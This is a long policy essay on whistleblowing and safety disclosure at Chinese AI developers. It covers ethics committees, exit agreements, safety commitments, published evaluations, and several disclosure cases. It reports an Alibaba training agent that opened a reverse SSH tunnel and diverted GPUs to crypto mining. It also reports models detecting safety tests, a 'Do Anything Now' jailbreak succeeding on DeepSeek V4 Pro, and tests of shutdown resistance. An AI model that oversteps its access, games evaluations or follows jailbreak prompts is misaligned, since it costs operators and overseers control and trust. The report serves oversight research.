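Managers have some reasons to pass a report on to the authorities. According to CMS, a company that learns of a suspected crime through a whistleblower may have to report it under Article 110 of the Criminal Procedure Law. A company can also reduce an administrative fine by reporting its own violation. Neither reason applies to a danger that breaks no rule, so an engineer who reports one depends on the managers' judgement.

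### Who inside the company could stop a release?

An ethics committee is the most promising place to take this kind of concern. Zhipu's Science and Technology Ethics (Review) Committee reviews models before development and again before launch. Under the national ethics rules of April 2026, such reviewers can suspend or stop a project, so on paper the committee can block a release. Zhipu does not report who sits on the committee or how often it has rejected a model, so outsiders can't tell whether it has real power or approves whatever the research team submits.

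Much of the safety work Zhipu describes concerns what its models write. The company keeps a database of more than 500,000 sensitive terms and aligns its annotation rules with "core socialist values". It also has a "Blue Team" that runs attack and defence tests. Its members would be among the first to know if a safeguard failed, and the ethics committee would be an obvious place to report it. But the company doesn't mention any right for the team to delay a launch.

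At MiniMax, the business teams are the first line of risk management, followed by the legal and internal audit teams. The company checks new products for legal risks before releasing them to the public. A model with a dangerous capability could pass such a check if no rule forbade its release. MiniMax's list of 24 issues that matter to its business includes product responsibility and information security, but not AI safety by name. Zhipu's list of 22 does include "Science and Technology Ethics and AI Security".

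Many Chinese companies also have a Communist Party organisation and a trade union. The Company Law provides for Party organisations inside companies and requires managers to consult the union on major questions about how the business is run. An employee with a safety concern might find it worth telling the Party secretary, who has Party contacts outside the company's hierarchy, but in private companies the secretary is often a senior manager too. The union is mainly useful when an employer wants to dismiss someone, because the employer must first give the union its reasons, and the union can object if the dismissal is unlawful.

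Neither body has statutory power to stop a model's release, and Zhipu mentions neither in its description of its model reviews. Both could still have informal influence. If a Party secretary phoned a city official about an alarming test, the company's managers would probably take it seriously.

### Exit agreements at American laboratories

American companies have also used contracts to keep their staff quiet. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by a group that supports AI whistleblowers, describes how OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements that permanently barred them from criticising the company. Apparently since 2017, those who refused had risked losing vested shares. Those who signed were also forbidden to acknowledge that the agreements existed.

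Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and safety at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign the company's exit agreement, which included a non-disparagement clause. His refusal put at risk shares worth roughly $1.7 to $2 million, about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After Vox published an investigation on 17 May, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares, dropped the clause from its standard exit agreements and released most former employees from it. Anthropic removed similar terms from its severance agreements and said it would not enforce the old ones.

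More than 500 people may have signed OpenAI's agreement before outsiders learned about it. Chinese developers could have similar clauses without the public knowing, because the people who know about them would be barred from disclosing them. Finding no trace of such clauses is therefore only weak evidence that they don't exist.

Companies have become only slightly more open about their whistleblowing policies since then. In mid-2025 OpenAI was the only one of six prominent Western developers to have published its policy. In January 2026 it was still the only major AI company to have published a full one, though Anthropic had shared details and promised to publish the rest. OpenAI expanded its policy that month. The policy recognises employees' right to report to government agencies, but AIWI doubts that its ban on retaliation is legally binding. AIWI also finds no clear separation between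 the people who handle reports and the company's executives, lawyers and HR staff.

According to AIWI, Meta, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu had not publicly said that their confidentiality agreements leave staff free to report safety concerns. MiniMax compares fairly well because it has said in writing that its agreements don't prevent reports to regulators, although it doesn't mention safety.

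The larger differences are outside the contract. Kokotajlo could talk to reporters without risking an espionage charge or an exit ban, and Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented Kokotajlo and the other signatories of an open letter pro bono. Even if a Chinese developer dropped every restrictive clause from its contracts, its engineers would still have to consider the secrecy laws before speaking to anyone abroad.

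### Culture or ordinary caution?

Some people attribute silence in Chinese workplaces to a culture in which employees defer to superiors, stay loyal to colleagues and look down on informers. Chinese has a scornful phrase for telling the boss about a colleague, "making a little report". A rival explanation is that Chinese engineers respond to risk as people anywhere would, and keep quiet because the law protects them poorly and punishes some disclosures severely.

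People in China do report things when the risk to them is small. The CAC's reporting system receives millions of reports a month, which is hard to reconcile with a general dislike of reporting. But most of those people were probably complaining about a stranger's post. Reporting a manager you work with every day is very different, so the volume of reports doesn't settle whether employees would speak up at work.

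Loyalty to employers looks fairly weak in the AI industry, where whole groups of researchers change companies for better pay. When Zhou Chang moved to ByteDance, more than 10 colleagues reportedly went too, which may show loyalty to their leader, although some may have wanted the senior positions on offer. A team that follows its leader to a new company might also keep quiet about a test result that the leader changed.

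Findings about deference among older staff at a bank or a state-owned factory might not apply at Zhipu, where 853 of the 937 employees are under 40 and about half have at least a master's degree. A young researcher with offers from rival companies can risk annoying a manager, unless a non-compete agreement rules out those jobs.

The OpenAI case is good evidence for the second explanation, because money and fear for one's job explain it quite well and Chinese culture can't explain it. OpenAI's employees worked in an American industry not known for deference, but hundreds apparently signed the exit agreement, and the public heard nothing about it for years. At least five later said that OpenAI had released them from it. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the open letter, which called for a right to warn the public about AI risks. Six signed anonymously,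 including four who still worked at OpenAI.

This doesn't rule out an effect of culture in China. The two explanations predict different behavior mainly where legal risk is low. If fear of punishment accounts for most of the silence, Chinese engineers should be fairly frank in internal meetings and careful with foreigners. If deference matters a lot, they should be quiet in internal meetings too. Outsiders rarely see such meetings, and questionnaires are a limited substitute because they usually ask what people would do in a hypothetical case. Better evidence would come from comparing the same company's offices in Shanghai and Singapore, or from counting internal reports before and after a company opens an anonymous line.

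Legal risk alone probably explains reluctance to disclose information abroad, since the possibility of a long prison sentence would deter people in any culture. Culture more plausibly matters earlier, when a manager says a result is fine and a junior engineer has to decide whether to disagree. Better whistleblower laws would do little to make that decision easier. A company could do more by having someone outside the team ask each evaluator, privately and before every release, whether they agree with the final risk rating. An engineer who objected would then only be answering a question, which takes much less courage than accusing a manager.

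## What do Chinese AI companies publish about the risks of their models?

Most leading Chinese developers have publicly promised to test their models and disclose what they find, which gives an evaluator who disputes a risk rating a stronger argument. But they have published few test results, and much of the public evidence about their recent models comes from outsiders.

### The promises of 2024

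In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The companies that signed promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework would define which risks the company considered intolerable and explain what it would do if a model came close to them. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul, although the organisers had approached others.

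A Chinese counterpart, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, followed in December 2024. An industry alliance guided by MIIT led the effort, and CAICT, the state research institute that also tests models, announced the commitments. Seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek. Zhipu appears to have signed both sets, because Singer counts only 16 of the 17 as making such commitments for the first time.

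Singer thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese text, because the wording is similar and sometimes identical. The Chinese text puts more emphasis on securing data and infrastructure, and it specifically mentions open-source models. The biggest difference is that the Seoul commitments centre on red lines, which are thresholds of risk that a company promises not to cross. A company could therefore test a model, find a dangerous capability, disclose it publicly and release the model anyway, without clearly breaking the Chinese commitments.

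| Chinese promise, as Singer describes it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| Red-team models (attack them on purpose) to find severe threats | Whether a released model has flaws, but not what the company's own testers found or when |
| Be open with governments and the public about capabilities, limitations and risks | Whether a public document exists, but not what the company told officials |
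| Set up an organisation responsible for safety | Whether the company names a team or committee, but not whether it can stop a release |
| Secure data and critical infrastructure | Very little, unless a breach becomes public |
| Take suitable safety measures for open-source models | A good deal, because anyone can test the files |
| Support basic research on the risks of large models | Whether papers appear |

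Both texts also include a promise to use frontier models to help solve global challenges, which almost any developer can say it is doing.

None of the promises Singer describes concerns employees who report a danger. A company could include a reporting line in its safety organisation, but the commitments don't require one. The Seoul text mentions insiders only as a threat, in a promise to guard unreleased model weights against them. It also encourages third parties to find and report flaws, which helps independent security researchers more than employees.

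No authority can fine a company for breaking either set of commitments, but the Chinese ones could become binding. In 2019 and 2020, working groups in the same industry alliance wrote recommendations and a joint pledge that became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the CAC also turned the red-teaming commitment into a rule, skipping a test would break the law, which it doesn't today, and an engineer who reported it would be reporting a legal violation.

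### Did the companies keep their promises?

A second round of the Chinese commitments took place in July 2025 at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the new version as slightly expanded, with marginally more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek did not sign. Thirteen Chinese companies later signed separate commitments on the safety of AI agents, according to AI Safety in China.

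Whether a Chinese company has signed safety commitments has so far been a poor predictor of whether it publishes anything. AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. Zhipu, one of the signatories, still had no published safety framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline. DeepSeek signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the second round of Chinese commitments, but it has since published a summary of its risk policy.

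Western signatories have also backed away from promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as companies that weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. Outsiders could detect such changes by comparing versions of those companies' published frameworks, but they cannot do this for Zhipu, which has never published one.

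### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The 2025 round of promises came out under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025 alongside the Paris summit. The association presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, so an engineer who wants to tell someone qualified about a dangerous model might reasonably think of it first.

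The China AI Safety and Development Association would probably be a disappointing choice. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that it mainly represents China in international discussions and advises the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, it doesn't appear to be set up to test frontier models itself. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and its listed address and phone number are at Tsinghua.

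The association's members are more useful to an engineer than the association itself. They include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. Several of the association's experts have spoken publicly about catastrophic risks. At its session during the 2025 Shanghai conference, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. Speaking privately to one of these people could reach senior officials faster than calling 12345. But they would be helping as a personal favour, with no duty of confidentiality, and the engineer would have no protection from their employer. Trade-secret law excuses disclosures to state bodies, but that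 would not cover telling a university professor.

### What is public about recent models

Both developers and outsiders have published risk tests of the latest Chinese models. Zhipu released its own cyber scores for GLM-5.3, as reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents tests by the British and American governments. The research group Neo Research tested models from three Chinese companies, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. The table lists the main public tests of a recent flagship model from each of four developers. Other outside projects cover some of the same models.

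| Model | Risks tested | Who tested | Developer's safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max | Jailbreaks, and whether the model recognises tests | Neo Research | None by June 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Biology, resistance to shutdown, jailbreaks | Concordia AI, paid by DeepSeek | 12-page summary, December 2026 |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | Cyberattacks | UK AISI and CAISI | None known |
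| Zhipu's GLM-5.3 | Cyberattacks | Zhipu | None by June 2026 |

DeepSeek's disclosure has improved the most. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that the documentation for V3.2, released in late 2025, did not mention any safety tests before release. Transformer accepted that the company might have run tests and kept the results private. That was a fair caveat, because a source told Chow, a South China Morning Post reporter, about an evaluation DeepSeek had not published. Outsiders could not tell whether DeepSeek had skipped testing or withheld the results. For V4, they have Concordia's full findings, including the awkward ones about shutdown.

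Zhipu's scores are less of an admission of risk, because they also advertise its model to companies that want to find holes in their own software. GLM-5.3 got 84.5 percent on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known software vulnerabilities, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop working attacks on real vulnerabilities, it came third behind those two among the models Zhipu tested. Zhipu had trained the model specifically for this kind of work. The scores are good information about a dangerous capability, but a high score for helping with a pathogen would attract no customers, so this example is weak evidence of whether Zhipu would publish one.

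Benchmarks chosen by the developer can also give a partial picture. On his blog, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes another group's results for GLM-5.3 on 100 randomly selected tasks from an internal benchmark. The model took full control of the target program in only 4 percent of the trials. The two results are compatible because finding a known flaw is much easier than using it to take control of a program. But someone who had read only the first might badly overestimate the model's ability to carry out attacks.

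Zhipu gave early access to GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, who used it in controlled environments. This is probably the most cautious step any of the four companies has taken with a dangerous capability, and outsiders can see it. Moonshot AI has also restricted offensive cyber uses of Kimi, judging by an October 2026 headline in AI Safety in China.

Moonshot opened Kimi K3's hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The British and American assessment of K3 seems to have appeared between those dates, since it describes the weights as still to come. According to Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, the assessment concluded that K3 roughly matched American frontier models from about six months earlier. The period between opening the service and releasing the weights is valuable because it is the last chance to act on a bad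 result before the weights are permanently public. Eleven days is enough for a preliminary test but hardly enough to fix a serious problem.

Two of these models already have successors. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and Zhipu now has GLM-5.4, which Willison also mentions. Results for the old versions may not apply to the new ones, especially if the developers trained them more on cyber tasks.

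### Alibaba's safety report

In April 2025 Alibaba published a report on large language models, written with a standards institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, that describes the company's safety work in unusual detail. AI Safety in China summarised the safety chapter, which covers a model from training to use.

Alibaba trains its models on examples adapted to Chinese regulations and culture, and logs its annotators' work. Before deployment, its red team attacks each model on a platform called Moyu, which simulates real use. A second tool, RedChain, automatically generates attacks in several languages and media, some over several rounds of conversation. Once a model is in use, Alibaba answers common questions from a library of approved answers and screens everything else with filters. It also sorts applications by risk. The highest class covers those that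 could significantly affect public safety, privacy, social order or economic stability.

The newsletter praised this as rare transparency from a major Chinese developer, and noted that many of the techniques are also used in the West. It also found that the practices focus mostly on complying with domestic rules, and that the report doesn't discuss catastrophic risks. For example, the report explains how Alibaba stops Qwen from giving an illegal answer, but not whether Alibaba has checked if Qwen could help someone make a pathogen, or what would happen if it could.

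Even so, a report like this can help an insider. If an employee knows that the red team did not test a particular model, an official can compare the employee's account with Alibaba's public statement that it conducts extensive testing before deployment. An investigator can use the description of the annotation logs to identify which records to request. If a company publishes only vague reports, or none, it has made no specific public claim that the employee's account could contradict.

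### Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI

The most thorough Chinese work on frontier risks comes from outside the big developers. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a risk-management framework with Concordia AI, along with its own test results. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, described the assessment as about 100 pages long, covering roughly 20 Chinese and Western models, with findings similar to those of Western laboratories.

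The laboratory set two thresholds for each risk, a "yellow line" that serves as an early warning and a "red line" beyond which the risk is intolerable. It tested models for manipulation of people, deception, self-replication, help with cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, and a few other dangers. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for manipulation, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow lines for biological and chemical risks.

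Those results describe the models of mid-2025 and are badly out of date. Concordia now runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform that regularly tests models from many developers. In May 2026, it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, the headline finding in Concordia's publication AI Safety in China was that its risk indices had risen severalfold and multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia launched a new version of the platform in July, so a change of method could explain part of the increase.

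This work shows that people in China know how to run dangerous-capability tests and have published alarming results about Chinese models without any known trouble. A developer that publishes nothing therefore can't easily claim that the methods don't exist or that the subject is forbidden.

### Thirty-one results for 857 models

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, tried to count how often Chinese developers publish safety results. It reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) relays the figures from a Reuters story.

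Only 31 releases, or 3.6 percent, had a published safety result that the researchers could match to a specific model. The result came out at or before launch for nine of them and after launch for the other 22. The researchers found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 releases. For the remaining 13, the company apparently said something about safety but gave no result for the model.

The 3.6 percent figure may make the situation look worse than it is. Chinese developers release many models, presumably including many that are small or minor variants of earlier ones, and nobody expects a biological-risk assessment for a model that runs on a phone. The count also goes back to 2021, when hardly any developer anywhere published such tests. A better measure would cover only each company's flagship models since 2024, preferably alongside the same count for American companies. Companies could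 also have run tests without publishing them, as SemiAnalysis acknowledged.

The launch figure is harder to dismiss. Even if only one release in ten was important, that would be about 86 models, and nine with results at launch would still be a small minority. Publishing results at launch matters most for open-weight models, because developers cannot recall them after release.

### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

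The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades companies twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, it collected public documents and survey answers on 37 indicators until 3 June. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, graded nine companies from A to F in six areas. The institute averaged the experts' grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0.

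| | Zhipu | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) | C+ (2.66) |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |

Zhipu and DeepSeek both fell from the D they got in the previous edition. The American company xAI and the French company Mistral also failed overall.

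Three of the index's four indicators for governance and accountability concern whistleblowing: whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The panel graded governance and accountability as a whole, so whistleblowing has no separate grade. The Future of Life Institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at Zhipu, Alibaba or DeepSeek, so it told each of them to establish and publicise a policy.

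This is slightly too harsh on Zhipu, which does have its anti-corruption line. The index also found that a written policy can make a company look better than it is. Meta got reasonable marks for the quality of its policy, but the institute thought the company undermined that policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

The grades for Chinese companies rest on little evidence. Of Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, only Zhipu answered the survey. All three companies received the same three main recommendations, word for word, which suggests the reviewers had little to say about how the companies differ. The institute also says the companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own leadership on safety. An index like this measures disclosure much better than safety, so it would give a bad grade to a careful developer that kept everything private.

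The DeepSeek grade is also out of date in one respect. The reviewers criticised the company for having no published framework, and it published its 12-page summary six months later. The next edition should show whether that summary is enough to earn a better grade.

### What open weights reveal

Open weights partly make up for the missing documents. A tester who has the weights can ask a model thousands of questions without the developer's permission, knowing that the developer can't change the model during the test. Other researchers can repeat the test on the same model a year later. If a model is available only through a hosted service, the developer can block a tester's account or quickly fix an embarrassing answer.

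Testers can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. This shows roughly what a criminal could get out of it by doing the same, which is the more important question for an open-weight model. CAISI found that the safeguards on Zhipu's GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those on American models, but the model seemed harder to jailbreak or hijack than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI warned that people who run such a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, however robust. The jailbreak result is therefore reassuring only about the hosted version.

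Safety test results are less reliable when a model can detect that it is being tested. Neo Research found this behaviour in Chinese models, and Concordia found it in DeepSeek V4. The Next Web points out that it also undermines China's compulsory content assessments, which assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does with the public. Open weights help somewhat, because they let researchers look in the model's internal activity for signs that it has detected a test and try to suppress them, which is impossible through a chat window.

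Neo Research got DeepSeek V4 Pro to ignore its safety training with "Do Anything Now", a three-year-old prompt that tells a model to stop following its rules. Qwen3.6-Max and Kimi K2.6 resisted the same prompt. DeepSeek's own staff must have been able to find this out in an afternoon, but outsiders can't tell from the weights whether they did or what they said about it before the release.

Outsiders can't learn most of what an insider knows from a model's released files, because the files contain no record of the training run, of stronger models kept inside the company or of engineers who objected to the release. If a model attacked a server during a training run and the team then trained the behaviour out of it, the released version may show no sign of it. Outsiders normally hear of such an incident only if the developer's staff write about it, as researchers at Alibaba did in one case.

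Some Chinese models have no public weights. Alibaba has usually kept the Max series, its strongest models, closed, and GLM-5.3 was at first available only to selected partners. A staged release is safer for the public, but independent testers learn less while it lasts. The Chinese government could also restrict downloads. When new export controls on AI appeared in October 2026, AI Safety in China did not expect them to end open-weight releases. If that forecast is wrong, outsiders will depend much more on company documents and insiders.

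### Why do the companies publish so little?

One reason people in the Chinese AI industry give is that US chip restrictions leave laboratories with less computing power for testing. Several of them made this argument to researchers from the Asia Society, an American think tank, at the 2026 Shanghai conference, according to its report *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. They had an interest in making it, since many also wanted Washington to take Chinese companies off its restricted lists. But the argument is plausible, because testing an agent thoroughly can take a lot of computing power, and a company short of chips will want to use what it has on the next model.

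A company of Zhipu's size also has few staff to spare, and a serious test for biological risk needs biologists as well as engineers. Alibaba and ByteDance are far larger, so this is a weaker excuse for them. AI Safety in China noted in October 2026 that ByteDance has a new safety department, so the company may do more testing.

Cost and staffing explain why a company might not run a test, but they are much less convincing reasons for keeping quiet about one it has already run, because publishing the result costs almost nothing. If Chow's source was right, DeepSeek had run an internal evaluation and said nothing publicly about it. A developer in that position more likely fears how others could use the result, such as a rival quoting it to customers or a foreign government using it to justify a ban.

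Regulators' priorities are probably the most important reason. The Asia Society found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority. Their safety work therefore depends on what officials ask about, which has mostly been content and information security. A safety team preparing for an official test on banned political content is unlikely to spend that time on loss of control. Even a state-led benchmark that began in July 2026 addresses data leaks and hallucinations (confident false statements by a model), according to Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*.

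Chinese government bodies are starting to pay more attention to frontier risks. CAICT has expanded its safety benchmark to cover them, and the CAC has named loss of control and the misuse of AI in biology as concerns. A Lawfare article predicts that binding rules on cyber safety will eventually follow, because hackers will use very capable open-weight models for attacks that embarrass the Communist Party. If companies mainly do what regulators ask, such rules could lead to a lot of testing quite quickly.

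Companies send the results of their compulsory assessments to the CAC, and the public doesn't see them. CAICT's evaluations work in a similar way. According to ChinAI, companies register their models, and CAICT tests them over the summer, then issues certificates and publicises results. But it has kept most results anonymous. Chinese officials may therefore know considerably more about these models than the public record shows.

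Chinese regulators receive more information than the public does, but it is hard to say how much more, because the compulsory filings mostly concern the content of a model's output. Foreign governments don't see these filings. They have only what companies choose to publish, including the model's weights if those were released.

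## What has come out of Chinese companies so far, and what happened to those who disclosed it?

Awkward inside information about Chinese AI companies has become public in at least three prominent cases since July 2025. An anonymous author posted it online in one case, a company's own researchers published it in a paper in another, and a foreign competitor found it in its own traffic in the third. Nobody in these cases openly accused an employer of ignoring a frontier risk. Older cases from medicine and drug sales are better evidence of what happens to people who speak up, because courts and official investigators later examined them in detail.

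### The Pangu account

In July 2025 an anonymous author who claimed to work on Huawei's Pangu models wrote that many colleagues knew one of the company's labs was passing off other developers' models as its own. *盘古之殇* (2025), roughly "The Sorrow of Pangu", alleges that this "small model lab" took a finished Qwen model from Alibaba, added layers, trained it a little further and presented it as a new Pangu. The previous Pangu of that size had 107 layers and the new one had 82, and the code still used the name Qwen. The author says the lab later did much the same with DeepSeek-V3. People in Huawei's cloud and devices businesses knew about the first model, and some outside customers received it.

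Some of the team first wanted to report this to an internal office the author calls "bcg" (presumably the one that enforces Huawei's business conduct guidelines). Managers reportedly stopped them, because the good results suited senior leaders too. The author presents this as hearsay, so it is weak evidence about Huawei, but it is the only description in these cases of a blocked internal report at a Chinese AI developer.

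The insider's account appeared only after an outsider had raised the question of copying. Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025. On 4 July an entity called HonestAGI posted a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub that reported a correlation of 0.927 between some of the model's parameters and those of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. Similar models usually stay below 0.7, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16*. *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (Zhang, 2025) reported that critics doubted the method could establish copying. Even the insider thought the analysis might not be strong enough. The insider's account was on GitHub by 6 July.

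Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab had answered the HonestAGI paper on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The lab admitted using some open-source code from other language models, but said it had followed the licences and marked the copyright (Zhang, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, 2025). The statement does not address the insider's account, and there is no sign that any regulator took up the matter.

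The head of the accused lab left Huawei in March 2026 to found a start-up. DIGITIMES's *Huawei PanguLM lead exits, reviving model controversy* mentions the dispute but reports no link between it and the departure. DIGITIMES's *Huawei's PanguLM comeback hinges on Richard Yu after credibility hit* reports that in June 2026 Yu, a senior Huawei executive who had taken over Pangu the previous autumn, acknowledged that the model had not performed well enough, but this falls well short of confirming the account.

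Nothing public shows what happened to the author, who planned to resign and had asked Huawei to take their name off some of the Pangu technical reports. The author proved they had inside knowledge by giving small details, such as the hotels where the team stayed in Suzhou and a Saturday afternoon tea that once included crayfish. But they did not publish internal records, for fear that Huawei's information security staff would catch them. They promised to post every day to show that they were safe.

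After a forum reposted the account, one reader there worried that its author would become "the second 251". The number refers to the case of Li Hongyuan, which Huawei staff would have known about. Police held Li, a former Huawei employee, for 251 days in 2018 and 2019 after the company accused Li of extortion in a dispute over severance pay. Prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence, and the state paid Li compensation.

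The Pangu account is about fraud more than danger, but it also matters for safety. The author complains that Huawei had strict rules on version control and on tracing each model's origins, and that the small model lab ignored them. If that is true, an inspector who relied on Huawei's own training records could have received a false history of a model, and only the staff would have known.

### Alibaba's agent that mined cryptocurrency

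The second case is much closer to a frontier risk. A team affiliated with Alibaba was training an agent called ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper, says that something was probing the internal network and that some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining.

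The team first suspected an intruder or a badly configured network. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals in several training runs, so the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training logs. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. In one instance, the agent had opened a "reverse SSH tunnel" to an outside computer. Because this kind of connection starts inside a network and lets someone outside come back in through it, a firewall that blocks incoming traffic may not stop it. The agent had also diverted some of the team's graphics chips to mining.

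No prompt asked for these actions, and the agent did not need them to complete its tasks. The paper calls them side effects of letting an agent use tools freely while it trains, and does not claim that the agent wanted money.

The facts came out because the team published them. The paper first appeared in December 2025 and the team revised it in January, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*. It is a long technical report about training software, and the incident takes up a few paragraphs. Hardly anyone outside the field noticed until March 2026, when Alexander Long, who runs the AI research firm Pluralis, pointed out the passage on X, according to MEXC's *The AI That Went Rogue*.

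The researchers themselves tightened the restrictions on the agent, sorted the problems in their logs into types, and built a system that plants security traps in ordinary coding tasks. They then trained the model on examples of an agent avoiding the traps. There is no public sign of an official inquiry. The CAC's incident rules might not have required a report even if they were already in force, since the loss from a few hijacked chips may well have been less than 5 million yuan.

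No report suggests that Alibaba or anyone else punished the researchers. Neither they nor Alibaba immediately responded to journalists' requests for comment, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

The ROME paper is good evidence that staff at a large Chinese company can publish an alarming incident under their own names, in fairly blunt language. It describes current models as "markedly underdeveloped in safety, security, and controllability". The team could present the incident as a problem it had found and was fixing, which made it easier to disclose. ROME is also a fairly small research model, with about 30 billion parameters, so the admission was less damaging to Alibaba than the same story about its flagship would have been. The paper's account of the incident leaves out dates, the number of episodes and the logs, so outsiders cannot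 verify the rest.

### Claude behind DeepSeek and Kimi

Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI secretly forwarded many of their customers' requests to its model, Claude, and collected the answers. Some staff at the two companies must have known how their companies handled these requests. Training a model on another model's answers is called distillation, and Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from doing it.

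No insider is known to have revealed this. Anthropic published the allegation on 10 September 2026 in a 154-page report on misuse of its models, which names seven Chinese developers. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, gives the main figures:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic counted | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
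| Moonshot AI | about 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | within the report's period, which ends in August |
| Xiaomi | just over 400,000 | the same |

Anthropic traced almost 300,000 of Moonshot's requests in one ten-day window to 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Some of the forwarded prompts contained sensitive military and government data, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026). Anthropic has a clear interest in the story because it competes with all seven companies, but it also has the server records.

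The CAC reacted quickly, and by 22 September it had summoned all seven companies and questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* and a post by one of its reporters. The inquiry was still open then, with no decision on a penalty, and neither company had commented publicly. In *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims*, Dellinger (2026) wondered whether the inquiry was a conciliatory gesture to Washington before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met.

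All the information about the CAC comes from unnamed people who spoke to an American news outlet, and The Next Web could not independently verify it. These people may be the real insiders in the case. They told foreign journalists about a Chinese regulator's confidential inquiry, which is legally risky if they work in China. The public does not know who they are or whether they got into trouble.

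The CAC concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose examples in the report raised the worry that users' data had reached an American company, even though Alibaba's alleged traffic was more than four times as large as theirs combined. An engineer at either company could have given the regulator the same facts months earlier, and judging by its reaction to Anthropic, the CAC would have been interested.

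### Has any employee warned of a frontier risk?

A search found no employee of a Chinese AI company who has publicly accused it of neglecting a frontier risk. The ROME researchers come closest, but their paper described a problem their team was already working on, and their employer presumably allowed them to publish it.

The individual who has come closest to such a disclosure is Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek. In November 2025 Chen told the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, which the government organises, that they "view the impact [AI] could have on society negatively", Gizmodo reported. Chen was representing DeepSeek at its first public appearance in almost a year. Chen warned mainly of job losses, according to RTHK's *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025), and disclosed nothing about any particular model.

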